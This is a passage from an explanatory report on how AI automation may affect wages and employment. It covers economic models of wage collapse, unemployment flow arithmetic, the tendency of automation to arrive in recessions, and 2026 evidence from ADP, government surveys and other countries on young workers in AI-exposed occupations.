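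### Why the losses may come late

Korinek and Suh calculated how wages change as machines become able to do more tasks. In one of their examples, the economy has a fixed stock of machines equivalent to ten times its labour force, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2. Their formulas give the following values, with output and the wage both set to 1 when there is no automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
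|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Until machines can do about 83% of tasks, each advance makes the remaining human work more valuable. After that, people compete for so few tasks that the wage falls by about 85%, to what a machine earns. A forecaster who had watched wages rise until machines could do 80% of tasks would have seen nothing in the wage data to suggest this fall. Adding machines as automation advances would postpone it, and different model settings would change where wages peak.

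The model has no unemployment, because wages fall until everyone has work. In a real economy, minimum wages, benefits and workers' refusal to accept very low pay would keep wages from falling as far, and people would lose jobs instead. Those losses might not show up in average pay. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how, near full automation, so few jobs can remain that total labour income collapses even though average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises.

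Employment in an occupation could stay steady for years while AI takes over most of the work, then drop quickly once AI can do the last few tasks. Steady employment until then fits both the view that people will always be needed and the view that AGI is close, so it can't show which is right. It would be more useful to know which tasks still require a person and how fast AI is improving at them.

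National employment would probably fall more gradually than employment in any one occupation. AI's abilities are uneven, so different occupations would lose their last human tasks at different times, and some employers would be slow to adopt the new systems. The national decline would be less gradual if many occupations still needed people for the same reason. If law, accounting and administration still need people mainly because AI doesn't detect its own mistakes, a model that did detect them would threaten jobs in all three at once.

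### If machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform all the tasks people can. They simulated four scenarios in which firms and households also invest in more machines:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | rise roughly in line with output, which grows 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
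| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | many tasks soon, but a long tail remains | collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation reduces the number of tasks that need people, while investment gives people more machines to work with, which makes human labour scarcer again. In the simulations, if some tasks always remain for people, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth slows if automation is faster than that, and stops above 18% a year. These thresholds are not forecasts, because the simulations use illustrative settings that produce output growth of 18% a year after full automation.

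If the model is changed so that a tenth of income goes to owners of resources in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if society chooses to keep enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep rising even when machines can do everything.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI more broadly, as knowing how to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. In his model, the economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, but it can grow without more supplementary work, which might include live performance and hospitality. As computing power grows, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too, and some supplementary work may remain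 entirely human.

People would still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If computing power kept growing while the number of workers did not, labour's share of income would approach zero. That could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and one human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which would give eight billion brains at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. Labour's share could fall much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same work.

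The path to that point depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as capacity grows, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and AI's ability is the limit, firms automate a task as soon as a system can do it. A group of workers may then do well for years before their pay falls suddenly, when AI becomes able to do the last task that required their skill. Governments have much less time to react in this second case.

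Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher with AGI than before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce there as they used to, so they should not end up with less. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage is 1.0 both with no automation and with full automation, but that is 85% below the peak. Today's workers already benefit from a great deal of automation, so a return to the starting wage could be a severe loss.

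*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to Restrepo, raises the same concern about starting from today's economy. It adds that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals may limit growth even with AGI. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages fails if the zone without AGI has to compete with the rest of the economy for such inputs, though he expects AGI to help expand their supply. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that pay would still reflect what workers produce if the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

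### Comparative advantage and its limits

Some economists reply that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. They draw on David Ricardo's theory of trade. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on legal work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version in which AGI is as far above people as people are above ants. Even then, using AGI for one job means not using it for another, so trade with people could be worthwhile.

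High computing costs would strengthen this argument. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting items. The study estimated that if the cost of automation halved every year, machines would be cheaper than people for half of these tasks by 2026, but people would still be cheaper for some in 2042.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could live on the pay. Suppose the computing power needed to match an hour of a bookkeeper's work costs $2. No employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour, and if the cost of computing halved, the limit would fall to $1. Cheaper computing might also make food and other goods cheaper, but land and energy could become more expensive if data centres needed them too.

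The theory also doesn't guarantee that any kind of work will be left to people alone. Restrepo points out that if AGI did some of the bottleneck work and people did the rest, the human part would soon hold back the whole economy, because the number of people grows slowly while computing power grows fast. The efficient response is to use AGI for the human part as well. AGI is then like a very large country trading with a small one in Ricardo's theory. The large country may produce both goods itself, in which case its own costs set the price the small country receives.

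The lawyer's secretary must also produce enough to cover the costs of employing them. An employer has to recruit, train and supervise a person, and may have to slow down an automated process so that person can take part. If those costs exceed $2 an hour, the employer gains nothing from hiring the bookkeeper, even at a wage of zero. Where the legal minimum wage is above $2, the bookkeeper would be out of work regardless of those costs.

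## How job losses turn into unemployment, and why recessions matter

A person who loses a job to AI counts as unemployed only until she finds another one or stops looking. The unemployment rate therefore depends on both how many people lose their jobs and how quickly unemployed people find work. An estimate of how many workers AI will displace covers only the job losses.

### Unemployment as a balance of flows

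Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. If E people have jobs and U are unemployed, sE people become unemployed each month and fU go back to work. Unemployment stops changing when these flows are equal. Setting sE = fU gives the steady unemployment rate:

U/(E + U) = s/(s + f)

Suppose 160 million people have jobs, s is 1.2% and f is 28.8%. Each month 1.92 million people lose their jobs. The unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f) = 1.2/30, or 4.0%, which is 6.67 million people. Each month 28.8% of them, also 1.92 million, find work. The average spell of unemployment lasts 1/f months, or about three and a half.

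If AI displaces another 15 million workers over ten years, 125,000 more people lose their jobs each month and s rises to 1.28%. The table compares this with faster displacement and with weaker hiring.

| Change | s | f | Steady unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20% | 28.8% | 4.0% |
| 15 million displaced over ten years | 1.28% | 28.8% | 4.2% |
| 15 million displaced over two years | 1.59% | 28.8% | 5.2% |
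| Job finding halves | 1.20% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| 15 million displaced over two years and job finding halves | 1.59% | 14.4% | 9.9% |

Halving the monthly job-finding rate, f, raises unemployment three times as much as displacing 15 million people in two years. This is because f affects everyone who is out of work, including the 1.92 million people a month who lose their jobs for ordinary reasons. A fall of that size is plausible. After the 2008 financial crisis, the rate in the United States fell by roughly 40%, and unemployment reached 10%.

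Unemployment also approaches its steady rate quickly. The gap between the current and steady rates shrinks each month by a fraction s + f, so at the starting values it halves in two months. If f falls by half, halving the gap takes about four months. Two years of heavy displacement would therefore be enough for almost the full effect to appear.

The formula assumes that people displaced by AI find work as fast as anyone else, but they may take longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a Goldman Sachs finding that people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 needed roughly one more month to find work than people who lost other jobs. At 625,000 displaced workers a month, an extra month of searching would leave another 625,000 people unemployed at any one time, raising the 5.2% in the table to about 5.6%.

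American data are close to the values in the example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million of the 163.2 million people with jobs in September were unemployed in October, so s was 0.96%. Of the 7.1 million people unemployed in September, 1.87 million had found work by October, so f was 26.2%. October was fairly typical, since in the Bureau's figures for June to September, s was between 0.78% and 0.98% and f was between 23.6% and 26.4%.

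With October's values, the formula gives 3.5%, but the actual rate was 4.1%. Most of the difference comes from people outside the labour force, whom the formula leaves out. In October, 1.81 million of them started looking for work, more than the number who went from a job to unemployment. A version of the formula that includes all moves into and out of the labour force gives 4.0%. The simple version is still good enough for comparing scenarios. Starting from October's s and f, the worst case in the table comes to 9.3% instead of 9.9%.

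### How displacement can miss the unemployment rate

Employers can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they made 5.4 million hires in September. To cut 15 million jobs, they would need to reduce monthly hiring by only 2.3% over ten years, or by about 12% over two. If the 12% reduction lowered every applicant's chances equally, f would fall from 28.8% to 25.5% and unemployment would settle at 4.5%, compared with 5.2% if employers used layoffs. Unemployment would rise less this way because some of the people not hired would already have a job or be outside the labour force.

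The Miami Herald reported in July that employers had stopped replacing people who left, and cited a survey in which one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. The unemployment rate doesn't count a graduate who gives up looking for a first job and takes another degree.

Older workers who lose their jobs may retire early. A government survey counted 7.4 million workers who lost their jobs from 2023 through 2025 for any reason related to their employer's business. Lichtenberg reports that among those who had held the job for at least three years, only 57.3% of people aged 55 to 64 had a job again by January 2026, whereas the figure for people aged 25 to 54 was 72.9%. Some of the older workers without jobs were still looking for work, and some had probably retired earlier than they wanted to.

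Displaced workers of any age can leave the labour force, and they would be hard to detect among everyone else who leaves. In October, 4.87 million Americans went straight from a job to being outside the labour force, three times as many as became unemployed. Most presumably left for ordinary reasons such as study, retirement or looking after children. An extra 125,000 displaced workers a month would increase this flow by 2.6%. It changed by more than that between July and August, when it fell by 370,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

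Other displaced workers take worse jobs. Among people in the same government survey who lost a long-held full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the previous survey. The survey covers all displaced workers, so this fall may have little to do with AI. A bookkeeper who now works full-time in a shop for two-thirds of her old salary has lost a lot of income, but she doesn't add to the unemployment rate.

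Unemployment also depends on how fast the labour force grows. If the labour force grows by 100,000 people a month, an economy with 4% unemployment must add 96,000 jobs a month to keep the rate steady. If it stops growing, no new jobs are needed. *Welcome to the new zero* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this break-even number may now be close to zero in the United States, and Rainey notes that the labour force shrank by a million over the past year. AI could therefore prevent tens of thousands of new jobs a month without raising unemployment, though the same shortfall would have raised it when the labour force was growing.

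### Where the figure of 15 million comes from

The 15 million in these examples is Goldman Sachs's ten-year estimate, about 9% of American workers. Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, explained the method on a Goldman Sachs podcast. He assumes AI will raise productivity by 15% once firms have fully adopted it, and multiplies this by the number of workers that technology has displaced in the past for each point of productivity growth. His estimate implies that each 1% gain in productivity displaces 0.6% of workers.

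In August 2025, Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had estimated 6–7%, within a range of 3–14%. They assumed the same 15% gain in productivity, so the increase to 9% must come from a higher estimate of how many workers each percentage point of that gain displaces. Goldman Sachs also estimated that 2.5% of American jobs would be at risk if firms across the economy adopted only the uses of AI that existed at the time. The 9% therefore depends heavily on what AI will be able to do later. It also depends on AI displacing workers at about the same rate as earlier technologies. Those technologies took over only part of the work people do, so the estimate would not apply to AGI that could do nearly all of it.

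In an October 2026 study, Briggs repeated the 9% as an upper figure and added that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%, or about 5 million jobs. He does not expect the losses to be permanent. In the podcast he said that if they are spread over ten years, unemployment should rise by less than one percentage point in any year. American employers create around 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, so creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, enough to absorb 15 million people in a decade. If AI displaced the same number in two years, job creation would have to speed up by 25% to absorb them.

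### Why firms may automate during recessions

Briggs's October study also examined when technology has displaced workers. Lichtenberg reports that it tracked the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, which mostly follow set procedures. The share held steady while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

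Briggs then compared industries and found that when technology raised an industry's productivity, unemployment rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more if national unemployment was already rising. For comparison, Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated that unemployment rises by 0.3 points for each point of productivity growth from technology, and that the effect usually fades after two years. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Their employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. At that rate, such an occupation would lose an extra 16% of its jobs in a recession that added four points to unemployment.

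Some of that extra loss might have happened without new technology. Many machine operators work in factories, and factories cut jobs in most recessions because customers put off buying cars and appliances. The fact that routine jobs did not return is better evidence of automation than their initial decline, because a factory that had only lost customers would hire again when those customers came back.

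Firms have a plausible reason to wait for a recession before automating, because interrupting work then loses them less profit. Suppose a firm can save $1 million a year by automating a department, but has to close the department for a month to do it. If the department makes a profit of $2 million a month in good times, the firm needs two years to recover the lost profit. If a recession cuts the monthly profit to $200,000, the same saving covers the loss in about ten weeks.

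Managers may also need an excuse to lay people off. Lichtenberg describes an essay in which the political writer Richard Hanania argues that AI will replace fewer people than many expect, because managers might keep employees whose work it could do. Their reasons include loyalty, having someone to share the blame, and not wanting to "feel like a bad guy". But a manager whose firm is losing money can't afford to be as generous, and employees are more likely to accept that the cuts are necessary.

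Automating during a recession raises s in the flow formula while f is already low, the combination that produced 9.9% in the table. Fortune (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that, relative to other displaced workers, those displaced by technology spend about three more weeks unemployed in a recession than at other times. Their risk of leaving the labour force, again relative to other displaced workers, is also five percentage points higher. People who leave the labour force aren't counted as unemployed, so even in a recession the unemployment rate would miss some of the damage.

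### The dispute over jobless recoveries

Employment used to recover quickly after American recessions. Before 1990, it grew by a little over 5% on average in the two years after a recession ended. After the next three recessions, it grew by just under 1% in the first two years. Economists call these later recoveries "jobless recoveries" because output grew again but employment hardly did.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), attribute jobless recoveries to the loss of routine jobs. They found that nearly all the decline in routine employment since the 1980s happened during recessions. Routine jobs had come back in earlier recoveries. If they had also come back in the later ones, total employment would have recovered about as quickly as it used to. On this account, technology gradually makes some jobs unnecessary, employers eliminate them in the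 next recession, and the people who held them take a long time to move into other kinds of work.

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They grouped American occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle, without deciding in advance which were routine. The two resulting groups roughly matched routine and non-routine work, and the cyclical pattern of employment in both changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly better after the three recessions.

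The main challenge to Jaimovich and Siu's account comes from other countries, which adopted the same computers and robots. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries before and after 1985, and industries that relied heavily on routine work with industries that did not. In the United States, they found the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu describe. In the other countries as a whole, employment did not recover significantly more slowly after 1985, and routine-intensive industries did not fall behind the rest. The results were the same when they classified industries by how much of their work robots could do.

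Graetz and Michaels conclude that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. Something particular to the American economy may therefore matter more, and they mention longer unemployment benefits and weaker unions as possibilities. Technology could still contribute if it leads to sudden job cuts only where employers can dismiss people easily, as most American employers can. Automation during recessions would then be a greater danger in the United States than in much of Europe.

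Their results are also relevant to Briggs's evidence. Across all the countries, routine-intensive industries lost more jobs than others during recessions, but this was already true before 1985, when computers were much less common. Some of the recession job losses that look like automation may therefore just reflect these industries' usual sensitivity to falling sales.

In *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan found that American recessions hurt workers at every skill level, including the highly skilled workers whom technology had favoured. They found no evidence that the loss of middle-skill jobs had caused the recent fall in the job-finding rate. Because this rate has such a large effect on unemployment, weak demand could cause most of the rise in unemployment during a recession, even if employers were automating at the same time.

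The 2020 recession fits none of these accounts neatly. American employers cut about 22 million jobs that spring and had restored nearly all of them two years later, so this was not a jobless recovery. But by Briggs's measure, routine jobs never regained their former share. Technology can change the mix of jobs after a recession without slowing the recovery in the total number of jobs.

### The date of the next recession

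If firms save their largest cuts for recessions, the date of visible job loss depends on the business cycle as well as on AI. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) predicts that any serious disruption will show up in a recession. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman forecasts 2.4% economic growth and no recession in 2027, and so expects AI displacement to have a larger effect only in "subsequent years".

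Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. In 2025, Goldman raised its estimate of the risk of an American recession to 45%, according to The American Bazaar (2025), and none followed. The estimate would have been little help to a firm or government trying to plan, since it made a recession only slightly less likely than not.

The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, or roughly a 15% chance of one starting in any year. Suppose AI becomes able to replace many office workers at the end of 2028, and employers wait for the next recession before they cut jobs. If the chance stays at 15% a year, the median date for the cuts is the spring of 2033, and the 80% interval runs from the summer of 2029 to early 2043. That interval is more than 13 years wide, even though the example assumes the date of capable AI is known exactly.

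The chance of a recession may itself depend on AI. Rainey notes that investment in AI has helped American manufacturers add jobs. A collapse in that investment could therefore start a recession. Investors would probably have become less optimistic about AI, but employers short of money could still use the systems they already had to cut staff. Job losses might then rise just as forecasters moved their dates for AGI further away. AI could also raise unemployment in a growing economy if it displaced people fast enough.

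When a recession comes, it will be hard to tell how many of the job losses AI caused. Employers cut staff in every recession, and some will blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Economists could compare AI-exposed occupations with others that lost about as many jobs in earlier recessions. It would be more reliable to check whether the exposed jobs return once output recovers, but after the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008 it took at least two years to see that lost jobs had not returned.

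## What employment data show up to December 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, while the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Economists had expected about 90,000 new jobs. Rainey quotes one economist who called the figures "awesomely strong" and another who called them "shockingly weak". They disagree mostly about how many jobs the American economy now needs to add each month, and hardly about AI. Until economists agree on that number, they can't say how many jobs are missing, let alone how many have been lost to AI.

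### Why the November report is hard to read

The number of jobs comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. The household survey showed 22,000 more people in work than in October but 178,000 fewer in the labour force, according to Lichtenberg. If all 178,000 had kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would have stayed at 4.1%.

An ageing population and lower immigration have reduced break-even job growth, the number of new jobs a month that keeps unemployment steady. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that break-even growth peaked at about 250,000 a month in 2023, fell to roughly 10,000 by July 2025 and averaged −3,000 over the rest of that year. It attributed the drop to immigration. Bank of America's estimate is about 20,000, and in August 2026 Oxford Economics estimated 50,000. November's job growth was close to break-even by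 the Dallas estimate but 56,000 jobs short by the Oxford one.

Even the decline in the labour force is uncertain. The labour force fell by a million over the past year, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics shows it growing by 1.6 million between July and October. The bureau also updates its population estimates every January, so year-on-year changes partly reflect those updates.

Interest rates also make it harder to attribute weak hiring to AI, because expensive credit discourages hiring whether or not a firm uses AI. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, reports that observers widely expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December for the second time since September. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high rates and inflation may already be making employers cautious.

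The first estimate for any month is also unreliable. The bureau initially reported 29,000 new jobs for September, raised the figure to 60,000 a month later, and then cut it to 3,000. November's figure will also be revised twice.

The losses in November were mostly in industries where AI can do little of the work. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Professional and business services, which include a lot of office work, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October. The information industry, which includes software and publishing, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October, but that is too small to notice in a national total.

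People looking for work have fared worse than people with jobs. Lichtenberg reports that 28% of unemployed Americans have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950. If AI is reducing hiring without causing layoffs, its effects should be clearest among people trying to get their first job.

### Young workers at firms that use ADP

The best-known evidence on this group comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study updated in August, followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Its sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

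They matched each employee's job title to an occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main exposure scores come from an earlier study in which the AI model GPT-4 rated how far language models could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. The study therefore found no sign of widespread job displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

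The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, based on a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The gap was already 15% by the simpler measure, so it has widened by four points in eleven months, not six.

The 19% measures how far employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind employment in the less exposed ones, not the share of jobs destroyed. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. If the more exposed group had grown by about 10%, as the less exposed group did, it would have reached about 63. The gap is therefore 12 jobs, although the age group as a whole lost only two. Someone who becomes a care worker instead of a bookkeeper widens the gap by lowering employment in the more exposed group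 and raising it in the less exposed one. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if all 12 jobs had been destroyed, the loss would be at most 1.2% of the sample's employment.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers in these occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for other young workers. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and less exposed jobs, though ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

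Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the data on Claude's use in Anthropic's Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell where people handed tasks over, and the effect shrank steadily with age, but the other occupations showed no such pattern. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is responsible for the decline, but it relies on Claude's classification of what its users were doing, and those users may not be typical of their occupations.

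### What else could have caused the gap

AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. Its figures differ slightly from the 19% because they come from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth | 95% margin of error |
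|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | 8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also changes the result very little, which counts against the idea that the gap is just a correction after technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic.

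Adjusting for education matters much more. It halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the margin of error includes zero. The adjustment is appropriate if graduates are doing badly because the pandemic disrupted their education and left them less prepared for work. But if AI is especially good at what people learn in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which favours AI as the explanation.

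A general slump in hiring could also have produced the gap. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a hiring freeze would hit that age group hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT, but a return to normal after the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Relative employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom and brought relative employment back to its old level by late 2022. It then kept falling for more than three years, including a period when interest rates were coming down.

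The dispute over remote work is still open. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a very similar method to ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Comparisons within individual firms agree in direction with the main result, but they vary in precision and are sensitive to how the researchers processed the data. The researchers present their findings as descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

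### Does the gap appear outside ADP?

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, and a higher proportion of their staff work in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a much more representative government survey. The survey's margin of error ranges from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

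The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the shortfall was 23.1 points in ADP's records and 21.3 in the survey. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell slightly behind in ADP's records but pulled well ahead in the survey. Some of this difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its responses. Young people may also be finding exposed jobs at employers outside ADP's sample. Both sources fit reasonably well with a gap that is real in white-collar industries but much smaller across the whole economy.

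Evidence on recent graduates is also mixed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use at work might first be widespread enough to measurably affect it. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

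*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. These declines may not show up in unemployment figures, since graduates who take worse jobs or return to study don't count as unemployed. A household survey could also easily miss the fall in employment. If a quarter of graduates had studied the exposed subjects, a 5-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only 1.25 points.

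The Budget Lab at Yale, which looks at workers of all ages, published its first report in October 2025. It found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, and that the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs wasn't rising, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Digital Applied (2026) reports that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, also found in March no detectable rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022.

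These findings are compatible with the Stanford gap. By the arithmetic above, the missing young workers would account for at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the ADP sample, so their absence would change the exposed share of employment by at most about a percentage point. Many of them may also not count as unemployed.

A larger estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other jobs have increased by 4.4 million. More than half of the 1.5 million is therefore growth that did not happen. The estimate depends on the assumption that white-collar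 employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found almost the reverse of the Stanford pattern. The two economists, who work at the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on how people use Claude. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but employment was unaffected. They did not separate young workers from older ones, which may be why they found no effect on jobs. The largest fall in wage growth, 24.3%, was among service workers. Low-paid service workers had unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could explain some of the slowdown.

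### Evidence from other countries

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 employees at 7,000 Danish firms for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They used Danish administrative records to compare people who used AI chatbots with people who did not, instead of relying on exposure scores. They found no significant effect on wages or hours. Their data cover AI adoption in 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could work alone for hours, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems firms can buy now.

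In October 2026, the Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, though total headcount showed no discernible fall. This resembles the Stanford result, and France has much stronger employment protection than the United States, so the pattern is probably not just a product of American labour law or of the mix of employers that use ADP.

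Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, a Head Topics report from November 2026, notes that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little AI exposure. Something other than AI must therefore be reducing youth hiring in Canada, and it could be doing the same elsewhere.

Call centres should be among the first workplaces where AI affects employment, because chatbots can already handle many customers' questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but it is still slow, at about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of those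 who left call centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry association says the country's industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so some of the work lost in rich countries may have moved abroad.

### How large an effect would have to be to show

A single month's figures can reveal only very large effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 119,000 employers, and its estimate of the monthly change in jobs has a 90% margin of error of 122,000. Goldman Sachs's ten-year estimate implies about that many displaced workers a month. The household survey, which covers some 60,000 households, is less precise. A monthly change in the number of people in work must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

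Sampling error matters less over a year, but researchers must still estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI. Estimates of break-even job growth range from −3,000 to 50,000 a month, a difference of about 640,000 jobs a year. The bureau also has to estimate hiring by firms too new to be in its sample, largely from data on the previous five years. If AI allows new firms to start with fewer staff, the published figures will be too high until the bureau corrects them against tax records. Over the past decade, those yearly corrections have averaged 0.2% of all jobs and reached 0.4%, or more than 600,000.

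Comparing occupations avoids some of these problems but depends on the exposure scores. Suppose a share m of the workers in each of two equal groups belongs in the other. The measured gap is then

measured gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap.

If a fifth of workers are in the wrong exposure group, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results for young workers using five other exposure scores, which is reassuring. But all of these scores are based on earlier systems, and agents in 2026 may threaten occupations that chatbots in 2023 did not.

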